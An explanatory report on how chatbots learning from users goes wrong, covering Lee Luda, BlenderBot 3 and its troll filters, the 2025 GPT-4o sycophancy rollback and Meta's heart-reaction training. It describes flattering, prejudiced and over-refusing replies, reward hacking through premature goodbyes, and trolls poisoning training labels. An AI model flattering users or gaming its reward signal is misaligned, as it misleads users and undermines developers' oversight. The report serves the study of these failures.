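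The 16% is based on posts from one forum over eight days, so it doesn't measure the share of Luda's users who were trolls. People chose which chats to post, and shocking exchanges make better posts than dull ones, so the sample may exaggerate provocation. But the researchers deliberately stopped collecting posts before trolls began arriving in large numbers, and later posts would probably have been more hostile.

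Double-faced users would be a problem for any company that trains on its chats. They are friendly in the chat and put their mockery in a title on a different website, so a filter that looks for abusive users would probably miss them, along with any prejudiced answers they had politely coaxed out of the chatbot.

### The penalty and the relaunch

On 28 April 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight violations of privacy law. It was the country's first penalty for indiscriminate use of personal data by an AI company. The apps' terms had mentioned "new service development", but the commission ruled that people could not have foreseen from this that their messages would be used in a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages, containing 22 first names and 34 locations, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yonhap's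 *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports that the company had also collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, 39,000 of them through Luda itself.

The penalty was for privacy violations, not for what Luda said about minorities. Users of the older apps also sued. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a Seoul court awarded them up to 400,000 won each in June 2025, and Scatter Lab appealed.

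Meanwhile the company had rebuilt the chatbot. Luda 2.0 officially launched on 27 October 2022 with a model that writes its own sentences, which greatly reduces the risk of sending a stranger's private message to someone else. Yoon notes that such a model is harder to control than a database, from which a company can delete a bad sentence. The new model also read up to 30 turns of a conversation, which gave users more opportunity to steer it.

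Scatter Lab tried to address both the chatbot's prejudice and its users' behaviour. Kim told Chea that three people would check the data for discriminatory content. *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* (Lee) reports that the company also introduced a model to detect abusive users and a system to penalise them. Scatter Lab judged 99.56% of a random sample of Luda 2.0's replies to be safe, above its target of 99%. At that rate, someone who received 300 replies in a day would get about 1.3 unsafe ones on average.

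## BlenderBot 3, 2022–2023: learning from the public while filtering out trolls

Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022. Within days it was repeating antisemitic conspiracy theories, and reporters compared it with Tay. BlenderBot 3 had not yet learned anything from the public. Its successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from users' conversations and gave fewer offensive replies than the original.

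Meta also published far more about its users than Microsoft or Scatter Lab did. It released 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them, 155,000 pieces of feedback, and two papers on how to train a chatbot on this data without it learning from trolls.

### Offensive replies in the first days

BlenderBot 3 was a research demonstration for adults in the United States. Meta built it by fine-tuning OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and gave it internet search and a long-term memory. A safety classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe, and the system replaced any reply labeled unsafe with a prepared answer. Users could give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it.

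Bloomberg (2022) reported that BlenderBot 3 claimed Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, found that it expressed uncertainty about whether Joe Biden was president. Popular Science's *Meta’s new chatbot is already parroting users’ prejudice and misinformation* includes an exchange in which it told a magazine that Jews "certainly are" too influential.

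BlenderBot 3 did not learn while it chatted, so the antisemitic remarks that weekend came from the model as Meta had launched it. That headline nevertheless blames the users, and Bloomberg similarly described chatbots as software that learns from interactions with the public. According to the launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company planned to collect conversations and feedback, improve the model with them, and then put the new version online. On 8 August, three days after the launch, Meta's Joelle Pineau added a note saying that the company had collected 70,000 conversations "which we will use to improve BlenderBot 3".

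A user could still have steered the chatbot within a conversation, and its memory might have carried something over from an earlier one. Neither explains a reply posted by the reporter Jeff Horwitz, who said it came from "a fresh browser and a brand new conversation" (reproduced in The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech*). The most likely source is the model's original training. CNN's *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* pointed to the large amounts of public online text that such systems train on, which for OPT-175B included Reddit discussions. BlenderBot's web searches could also have turned up conspiracy theories.

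The case therefore resembles Lee Luda's, in which users mostly elicited prejudice that was already in the chatbot. BlenderBot 3 also backed down easily when challenged. When Popular Science objected to the remark about Jews, the chatbot first cited studies of Jewish intelligence, then apologised and changed the subject.

Meta had encouraged the misunderstanding by announcing that the more people interacted with the model, the more it learned from its experiences, much as Microsoft had promised that Tay would get smarter. Meta defended its decision to launch the demonstration (Meyer, 2022) and kept collecting data.

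### How users behaved

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the launch to 17 November 2022. They called a conversation "adversarial" if BlenderBot's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in it. By this measure, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial, and they contained 29% of all the messages people wrote. The paper gives the overall share as around 30%.

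The figure is a rough measure of trolling. An average conversation had about 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough for it to count as adversarial, and the researchers describe the threshold as relatively arbitrary. They then had paid raters judge a sample of about 13,000 messages from both groups. Three people rated each message, and the majority decided the label.

| Raters' verdict | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
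|---|---|---|
| User messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| User messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot replies judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot replies judged inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

In both groups, users wrote inappropriate messages far more often than the chatbot did. The chatbot's rate was four times as high in adversarial conversations, which is consistent with hostile users provoking it. However, part of the difference may come from the definition of "adversarial", because an offensive reply from the chatbot could have helped get a conversation classed that way.

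Polite users saw inappropriate replies too. The raters' percentages, applied to all of the chatbot's replies in the period, imply roughly 19,000 inappropriate replies in adversarial conversations and 12,000 in standard ones. If Meta had thrown away every adversarial conversation before training, more than a third of the inappropriate replies would have stayed in the data.

The amount of trolling also depended on publicity. Before the release, Meta tested the system on a few people who came through advertisements, and hostile conversations were much rarer. After the launch drew press coverage and social media posts, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. People who respond to an advertisement may be politer than people who have read about a scandal, but Tay's offensive tweets had similarly attracted more trolls.

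Xu and colleagues suggest that design can reduce hostility. In a separate study of BlenderBot's interface, Meta's researchers found that a friendly cartoon face helped draw people into friendly conversations. Most players behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier Meta game that scored them on how well they acted out a character.

### How reliable were the ratings?

Users flagged 2,272 replies as inappropriate, and the raters judged 46% of those replies to be good. Some of the flags may have been pranks or accidents, and some users may have seen an offence that the raters missed. Trolls can't account for most of the disagreement, because the raters rejected 44% of the flags from standard conversations, compared with 50% of those from adversarial ones.

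Users also did not flag nearly all of the inappropriate replies. If there were about 31,000 of them, as the raters' percentages imply, the flags that the raters upheld covered at most 4%. Most people never rate anything, and the rest rate only a few messages. A company that treated unflagged replies as approved would therefore train its next model on almost all of the inappropriate ones.

Thumbs-ups were more informative. The raters judged 90% of liked replies good, compared with 82% of replies that users had not rated. In adversarial conversations the figures were 81% and 77%, so even people abusing the chatbot tended to like its better replies. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in those conversations was probably sincere.

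### SafetyMix: testing filters against known trolls

Troll filters are hard to test on real conversations because nobody knows for certain who the trolls are. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using an artificial test, SafetyMix, with trolls they had created themselves.

The researchers started with 30,000 messages that paid workers had written for an earlier project, each reliably labelled safe or unsafe. About 10% were unsafe. Half of the messages were ordinary, and the other half were deliberately difficult, such as an insult that contains no offensive word. For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 messages and divided them among simulated users, about ten each. Helpers labelled their messages correctly, while trolls, who made up half of the users, gave false labels in one of several ways.

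The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled messages. Only a tenth of the test messages were unsafe, but the error rate gives the safe and unsafe groups equal weight, so a classifier that called everything safe would have an error rate of 50%.

The filters all begin by checking users' labels against a model's predictions:

1. Split the training messages into several parts, set one part aside, and train a model on the rest.
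2. Use that model to predict the labels of the messages set aside, and repeat until every message has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
3. Compare the predictions with the users' labels and remove suspicious data.
4. Train the final classifier on what remains.

The filters differ in the third step. Filtering by example removes each message whose label conflicts with the prediction. Filtering by user measures how often each person's labels conflict with the predictions and removes all messages from anyone above a threshold. The combined filter first removes the users with the most frequent conflicts, then the remaining conflicting messages.

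Suppose the model flags seven of a troll's ten labels and two of a helper's ten as wrong, and the threshold for removing a user is one half. Filtering by example leaves three of the troll's messages in the data, and some of their labels may be wrong. Filtering by user removes all of the troll's messages but keeps the helper's two flagged labels. The combined filter removes the troll's ten messages and the helper's two, whose labels may have been correct.

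The table gives the final classifier's error rate under each method. The last column gives the error rate when the researchers used their own knowledge of the trolls to remove every false label.

| Type of troll | What the troll submits | No filter | By example | By user | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | – | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Ordinary messages, 80% with the wrong label | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
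| Master | Difficult messages, 80% with the wrong label | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Ordinary messages, 80% with a random label | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Messages of all kinds, all marked safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Messages of all kinds, all marked unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight | Difficult unsafe messages, all marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

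The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were helpers. When half were standard trolls, 40% of the labels were wrong and the error rate rose to 31%. The combined filter cut the error rate to 12%, not far above the 8% that perfect removal achieved with the same data.

Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages against standard trolls because it also discarded the fifth of these trolls' labels that were correct, and that loss mattered in a training set of only 200 messages. The combined filter found 83% of the false labels, but nearly half of the labels it removed were correct. With no trolls, it raised the error slightly, from 4% to 5%.

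### Why gaslight trolls defeated the filters

A gaslight troll submits only offensive messages that are hard to recognise and marks them all as safe. The combined filter made the classifier worse against these trolls, raising its error from 21% with no filter to 28%.

The filters rely on a model trained on the same users' labels. Other trolls leave some correct labels in the data for that model to learn from, but here every example of subtle abuse is labelled "safe", so the model learns to accept such messages. Filtering by example caught only 12% of the trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it removed had been labelled correctly.

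Losing correct labels is especially harmful in this case. If a tenth of the helpers' messages were unsafe, as in the original collection, only about ten of the 200 training messages would have been correctly labeled "unsafe". If a model has learned to classify most messages as safe, its predictions are likely to contradict those ten labels first. Without them, the final classifier has almost no examples of the unsafe messages it is supposed to detect.

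This explanation is incomplete. Filtering by user removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and none of the helpers', yet the error still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the lopsided labels and the difficulty of the messages both contributed, but they don't explain this result. The 24 messages used to tune the training came from the same contaminated source, which may have increased the error.

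Gaslight trolls may be the most realistic of the six. Most people in a real chat don't label messages, and if a company treats unlabelled messages as acceptable, an abusive user has the same effect as a gaslight troll without trying to deceive anyone. Some of Luda's users, who were friendly to the chatbot in the chat but mocked it elsewhere, would be hard to catch for a similar reason.

Ju and colleagues also tried filtering on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot conversations, where paid raters had decided which messages were bad. They scored each message *x* with a weighted average,

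score(*x*) = α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*,

where *f*(*x*) measures how acceptable the message is and *g* is the average for the same user's other messages. This found bad messages more accurately than judging each one alone, because people who send one abusive message tend to send more. The scores came from a classifier already trained on reliably labelled data, so the users being judged had no influence over it. That is probably the better defence against gaslight trolls, although the researchers did not test it in SafetyMix.

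None of these filters can do much about a prejudice that most users share, because they are designed to detect users who stand out. They might even strengthen the prejudice, because if a few users flagged a stereotype that everyone else accepted, their labels would conflict with the model's predictions and the filter could discard them as trolls. This problem could not show up in tests on SafetyMix because all of its honest users agreed on the correct answers.

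### How Meta trained BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues first needed a reward model to tell good replies from bad ones. One version, trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, agreed with paid raters 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%. A version trained on 22,928 judgements from paid raters, about a quarter as many labels, reached 88.8%, though it had an advantage because the test measured agreement with other paid raters. Combining these judgements with the filtered user ratings raised agreement to 89.2%.

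The researchers then tried several ways of using the conversations on a smaller model with 3 billion weights. They scored the results with their reward model, which biases the scores toward methods that had used it in training.

| Training method | Replies the reward model judged good |
|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 (small version) | 83.3% |
| Imitating everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Imitating all of the chatbot's own replies | 84.2% |
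| Using users' ratings directly | 85.1% |
| Using a reward model trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| Using the full reward model | 90.4% |
| Using the full reward model, second round | 94.5% |

Training the chatbot to copy users' messages made it worse, probably because a third of those messages were poor. Users' ratings of the chatbot's replies were much more useful, especially once a reward model trained on them predicted ratings for the many replies that nobody had rated.

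The researchers used ordinary training on replies that the reward model rated good, which makes such text more likely. For bad replies, they used a technique called Cringe loss. At each piece of the reply, it picks another piece of text that the chatbot gives a high probability at that point, and adjusts the weights to favour the alternative.

Training with the reward model improved the small model's replies but made them less safe in the most hostile conversations, where the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model put too much weight on qualities other than safety and approved some offensive replies. If so, this small experiment is an example of users' conversations making a chatbot less safe despite the filtering.

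The problem was fixed by training the model on different replies to hostile conversations. Each unsafe reply from the chatbot was replaced with a polite refusal that named the topic. When every refusal used the same standard wording, the model started refusing harmless messages too, and the share of replies judged good fell to 39.7%. Varying the wording and also training the model not to refuse in safe conversations brought this share back up to 90.4%, while 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were rated safe. The classifier that measured safety had also chosen the training examples, so the 99.6% may be too high.

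For the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, Meta labelled replies using both the reward model and an updated safety classifier. It also discarded approved replies from any user who had written something unsafe, following the SafetyMix finding that a user's other messages are informative. Hostile users had helped improve the safety classifier. After the researchers trained it on labelled examples from the public demonstration, its score on those conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed abuse and false alarms. This comparison put the old classifier at a disadvantage because the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had already failed to stop.

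Meta trained the model in three rounds, each time adding new replies from the latest version. Paid raters rated 85.3% of the original BlenderBot's replies good. The share rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

These rounds resemble the loop that can amplify a bias, since each model learned from the previous one's output. But the labels came from a reward model based largely on paid raters' judgements, not from new user approvals. Repetition strengthened whatever the reward model scored highly, which in this case was mostly better replies. If the reward model had had a political lean, repetition could presumably have strengthened it just as steadily.

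The gain from 85.3% to 94.4% comes from conversations the researchers had selected as safe, so it is weak evidence of how BlenderBot 3x handled trolls. Meta also tried the new model on the public website. In 957 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5% of its replies, compared with 2.1% for the old model, and flagged 0.07% as inappropriate, compared with 0.15%. The numbers of flags were small, but the drop was consistent with the raters' verdicts.

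BlenderBot 3x therefore shows that learning from the public can make a chatbot less offensive, at least when the developer pays for independent judgements and filters what it collects. It doesn't show whether the improvement would last. Ju and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate or correct themselves if a chatbot repeatedly learned from users, and Xu and colleagues did not train another model on people's conversations with BlenderBot 3x.

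### What users notice and model judges miss

Paid raters are expensive, so a developer might prefer to have another language model decide which user feedback to trust. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend studied the corrections and complaints that people write during chats and found a serious weakness in this approach.

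The researchers asked two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, to revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. In one experiment, they had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in existing answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or swapping one name for another, and write the feedback on them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of these errors without feedback and 96% with it, while Qwen3-8B fixed 43% without feedback and 78% with it. Simply stating that something was wrong also helped a little.

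The other experiment used 1,000 cases from real conversations. The researchers kept only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and just under half passed their automated check. A user might reasonably ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, but a model that learned from that feedback would start giving everybody vegan recipes. With the remaining feedback, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems, up from 70%, and the smaller one resolved 53%, up from 26%.

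The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions. In the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Improvements in style often swayed the judge, and it did worst on problems that a model could not solve without help. Someone relying on such a judge would conclude that the feedback was useless in many of the cases where it had helped most.

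The results for real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. The researchers used a model to judge whether each revision had solved the problem by checking whether it did what the user had asked for. A sycophantic revision that followed a mistaken user's request could therefore count as a success. Human checks agreed well with the model's judgments on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but only weakly on real conversations (0.24). The researchers also tested revisions of single answers and did not train a model on the feedback, although they expect the same pattern in training.

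Even with these limits, the finding is a problem for filters like those in SafetyMix, which treat disagreement with a model as a sign of trolling. A user who corrects an error the model cannot detect will also disagree with it. To tell that user from a troll, a developer needs evidence from outside the model, such as judgments from the independent raters Meta paid to check BlenderBot's replies.

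## ChatGPT and Meta AI, 2025: user ratings as a training signal

On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to ChatGPT that it had finished releasing three days earlier. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI thought that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, but it never showed by how much. Meta came closer to measuring such an effect in an experiment it published that July. It trained versions of its chatbot that differed only in how much users' heart reactions counted in training. The versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and less helpful, and they said goodbye far too often.

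Trolls matter little in either case, because most of the ratings probably came from people who liked what they had just read. BlenderBot 3's developers did have to worry about people who abused the chatbot or rated it falsely.

### How a small weight can change which answer wins

Companies usually train a chatbot on several reward signals at once and give each one a weight. In the simplest arrangement, the total score of a response is

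total = main signal + *w* × predicted user approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer scores 0.70 on the main signal, which covers qualities such as accuracy, and 0.30 on predicted approval. A flattering answer scores 0.65 and 0.80. (These numbers are invented.) Without the approval signal, the candid answer wins. The flattering answer is only 0.05 behind on the main signal and 0.50 ahead on approval, so it wins once 0.50*w* exceeds 0.05, which happens when *w* is above 0.1. At a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer totals 0.89 and the candid one 0.79.

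A signal's influence depends on how much its scores differ between answers, as well as on its weight. Approval has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the main signal, but these two answers differ widely in approval and hardly at all on the main signal.

Small changes that are harmless separately can also favor flattery when combined. If approval has a weight of 0.06, the candid answer still wins, by 0.718 to 0.698. Suppose the company also rewards answers that bring users back the next day, and that this signal gives each answer the same score as approval does. With a weight of 0.06, it would also be harmless on its own. With both signals, the flattering answer wins by 0.746 to 0.736. A company that tested each change separately would not see the problem until it combined them.

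Training rarely switches a model completely from one answer to another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. In this version,

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

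where β is the strength of the optimisation. Training therefore multiplies the odds of flattery against candour by e^(β × difference in reward). Take the weight of 0.3, where the difference is 0.10, and a model that originally flatters 20% of the time. With β at 10, the odds grow about 2.7 times and the flattering share rises to 40%. With β at 20, it rises to 65%. If the company had left approval out, training at the lower strength would have cut the share to 13%. This is the same kind of growth as in repeated rounds of training on approved responses, except that a single training run can produce it.

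Shapira and colleagues also tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief, and collected 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate answers grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others.

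### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive. It expected the change to be subtle and did little to announce it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already prohibited this. Fortune quoted its line that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

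On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account of how the update got through its checks. The automated test results were good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's expert testers did not specifically report sycophancy, but some said the model "felt" slightly off and several worried about its tone. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the users' approval and launched the update.

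Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch. An A/B test of this kind is poorly suited to catching flattery, because if people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, they will probably also prefer the version that agrees more.

Journalists later described a stronger internal warning. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model, but OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. By this account, OpenAI based its decision on how much people used the chatbot as well as whether they said they liked it.

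By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy more like a safety problem. It would test for it before releases and be prepared to block a launch over a model's personality or reliability, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also take testers' impressions more seriously and consider letting volunteers try updates early. In its first account, the company said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should be a better guide than a thumbs-up given right after a flattering response, but it still measures whether users are pleased, and people can be pleased for months with a chatbot that confirms their prejudices.

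### How much did the ratings contribute?

OpenAI's two accounts differ in how much weight they give to user ratings. In the first, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which makes the ratings sound like the main cause. The second is more cautious, explaining that the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" in combination. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

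To separate these causes, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model that differed only in the thumbs signal. Neither account reports such a test or gives the signal's weight.

There is also evidence of trouble that the April update can't explain, because it began earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. If the earlier version was already encouraging people too much, the update made an existing tendency worse, and the rollback only returned ChatGPT to that earlier level.

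Learning from ratings was not entirely new for OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that the company seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, note that OpenAI had already used feedback on false answers in ChatGPT, together with other labelled data, to train the reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. The effect of ratings may depend largely on whether a company uses them to find particular errors, which it can then check, or treats approval as a goal in itself.

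Memory is a plausible partial cause because it can increase sycophancy without any training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested this with 3,298 messages written to get a chatbot to agree when it shouldn't. The researchers gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. A matching profile placed directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, so the average probably doesn't describe ordinary use of ChatGPT's memory.

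Users' ratings probably helped change the system, and the change reached everyone who used the updated model. A full feedback loop would have required OpenAI to train another model on ratings of the sycophantic one, but the company withdrew the update after a few days, before that could happen.

### Why agreement counts as a bias

Sycophancy is a systematic bias in a chatbot's answers whose direction depends on the user. If one user blames immigrants for high rents in their town and another blames landlords, a sycophantic chatbot agrees with both. Its answers may therefore look balanced when averaged over all users. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about the people whose preferences train a reward model. These raters' bias need not favour either side of a debate, because they can reward agreement with opposing views on the same topic.

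Sycophancy is easy to miss because neutral questions from a new account give the chatbot no opinion to agree with. To detect it, an investigator has to ask the same question several times, claiming a different view each time, and check whether the answer changes.

A chatbot can also reinforce a user's prejudice without being prejudiced itself. If a user states a stereotype and the chatbot endorses it, the user's own opinion seems to have been confirmed by an independent source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages in which the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14% of those in which the user seemed open to it.

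It is less clear that people generally reward such agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this on three public collections of human preferences, using an AI grader to judge how far each response agreed with the user. For each collection, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which people preferred the one that agreed less.

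| Collection | Who chose between the responses | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they were the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

People had a weak overall preference for agreement, and it was often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the simple explanation that people like flattery and chatbots learn it from them. But in Chatbot Arena, which comes closest to ordinary users rating a product, people clearly favoured responses that endorsed invalid moral claims.

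Shapira and colleagues suggest that thumbs-up ratings in particular might reward agreement because raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. This should matter most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since the rater then shares any misconception the user holds. The explanation is only a conjecture, and the three collections give it mixed support. The result for invalid moral claims fits, but the crowdworkers, who were only imagining themselves as the user, showed the larger preference for agreement overall. The collections also differ in topics and instructions, so a proper test would have different people rate the same answers.

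### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta's experiment included a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's accounts lack. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reactions from Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Users could press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether people would keep using the chatbot. When the share of replies that received a heart on a person's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer.

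The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers collected a million examples from real conversations. Each contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and whether the reply had received a heart. They oversampled the replies with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data.
2. They trained a reward model on these examples to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart.
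3. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

Meta used separate sets of prompts for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and mixed the three sets in training. The business-plan example instead adds approval directly to each reply's score. The conflict is similar, because more training on hearts leaves less for helpfulness and safety.

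Before this, the researchers had tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta saw when real users tried those versions. The researchers proposed using the reward model, along with other checks, to block releases that users would like less. Like OpenAI's A/B test, such a check would favour the same behaviour as the training.

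Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three new versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in users' hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

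Because hearts are so rare, the gains were small in absolute terms. Per million prompts, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain is just under 1% to about 19%, while the aggressive version's gain is much more certain. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person may have written many of them, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

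Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. The scores come from a reward model and have no natural zero, so the percentages are hard to interpret, but both versions clearly scored lower. Replies became more positive and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

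Users tended to give a heart as they were leaving, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned to predict hearts for goodbyes, although most of these users had presumably decided to leave before the chatbot said goodbye. Training then made such messages almost four times as common in the aggressive version, which answered one user's repeated gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

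This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Meta AI learned to end conversations early even though nobody had asked it to and no troll had tried to teach it to.

The reward model also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering the data with a simple safety classifier, but this barely helped, probably because a filter can remove bad examples but cannot add hearts to good refusals. BlenderBot 3's troll filters would not have helped either, because nearly all users rated refusals this way. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety signal to protect refusals. Unsafe replies still became slightly more common in both versions trained on hearts.

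Meta measured tone, helpfulness and safety, but not whether the chatbot agreed more with users' opinions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. But the researchers found their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage a false answer that sounded warm. They also collected hearts for only one round of training. In a second round, the reward model would have learned from people's reactions to a chatbot that was already saying goodbye too often.

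### Who gives ratings, and about what

When only one message in a thousand receives a heart, a few people can strongly influence the reward model. Their tastes and their reasons for using the chatbot may differ from everyone else's. At Meta, hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. A reward model trained on these hearts has much less evidence about what people value in other conversations, such as questions about tax law.

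Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback in the app. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. About two fifths had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and just over half of those who gave ratings did so about half the time or more when they used ChatGPT. If these respondents are typical, a fairly small group of enthusiasts supplies much of the feedback data.

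Users who wrote comments as well as ratings mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, report bugs or improve ChatGPT for their own tasks. Of the motives listed in the survey, social and ethical concerns were the least common. A user who gets working code from a chatbot may not bother to report a stereotype in the explanation. People who don't use ChatGPT cannot rate it. If a chatbot insults a group in a private conversation, only the user, who may have enjoyed the insult, can give the response a thumbs-down.

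The survey can't show what ChatGPT's raters are like today. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, online forums and a paid survey platform, and surveyed them within six months of ChatGPT's launch, when most users were early adopters. Respondents also reported their own behavior. The results are more useful for showing that raters can differ from other users than for measuring how much they differ.

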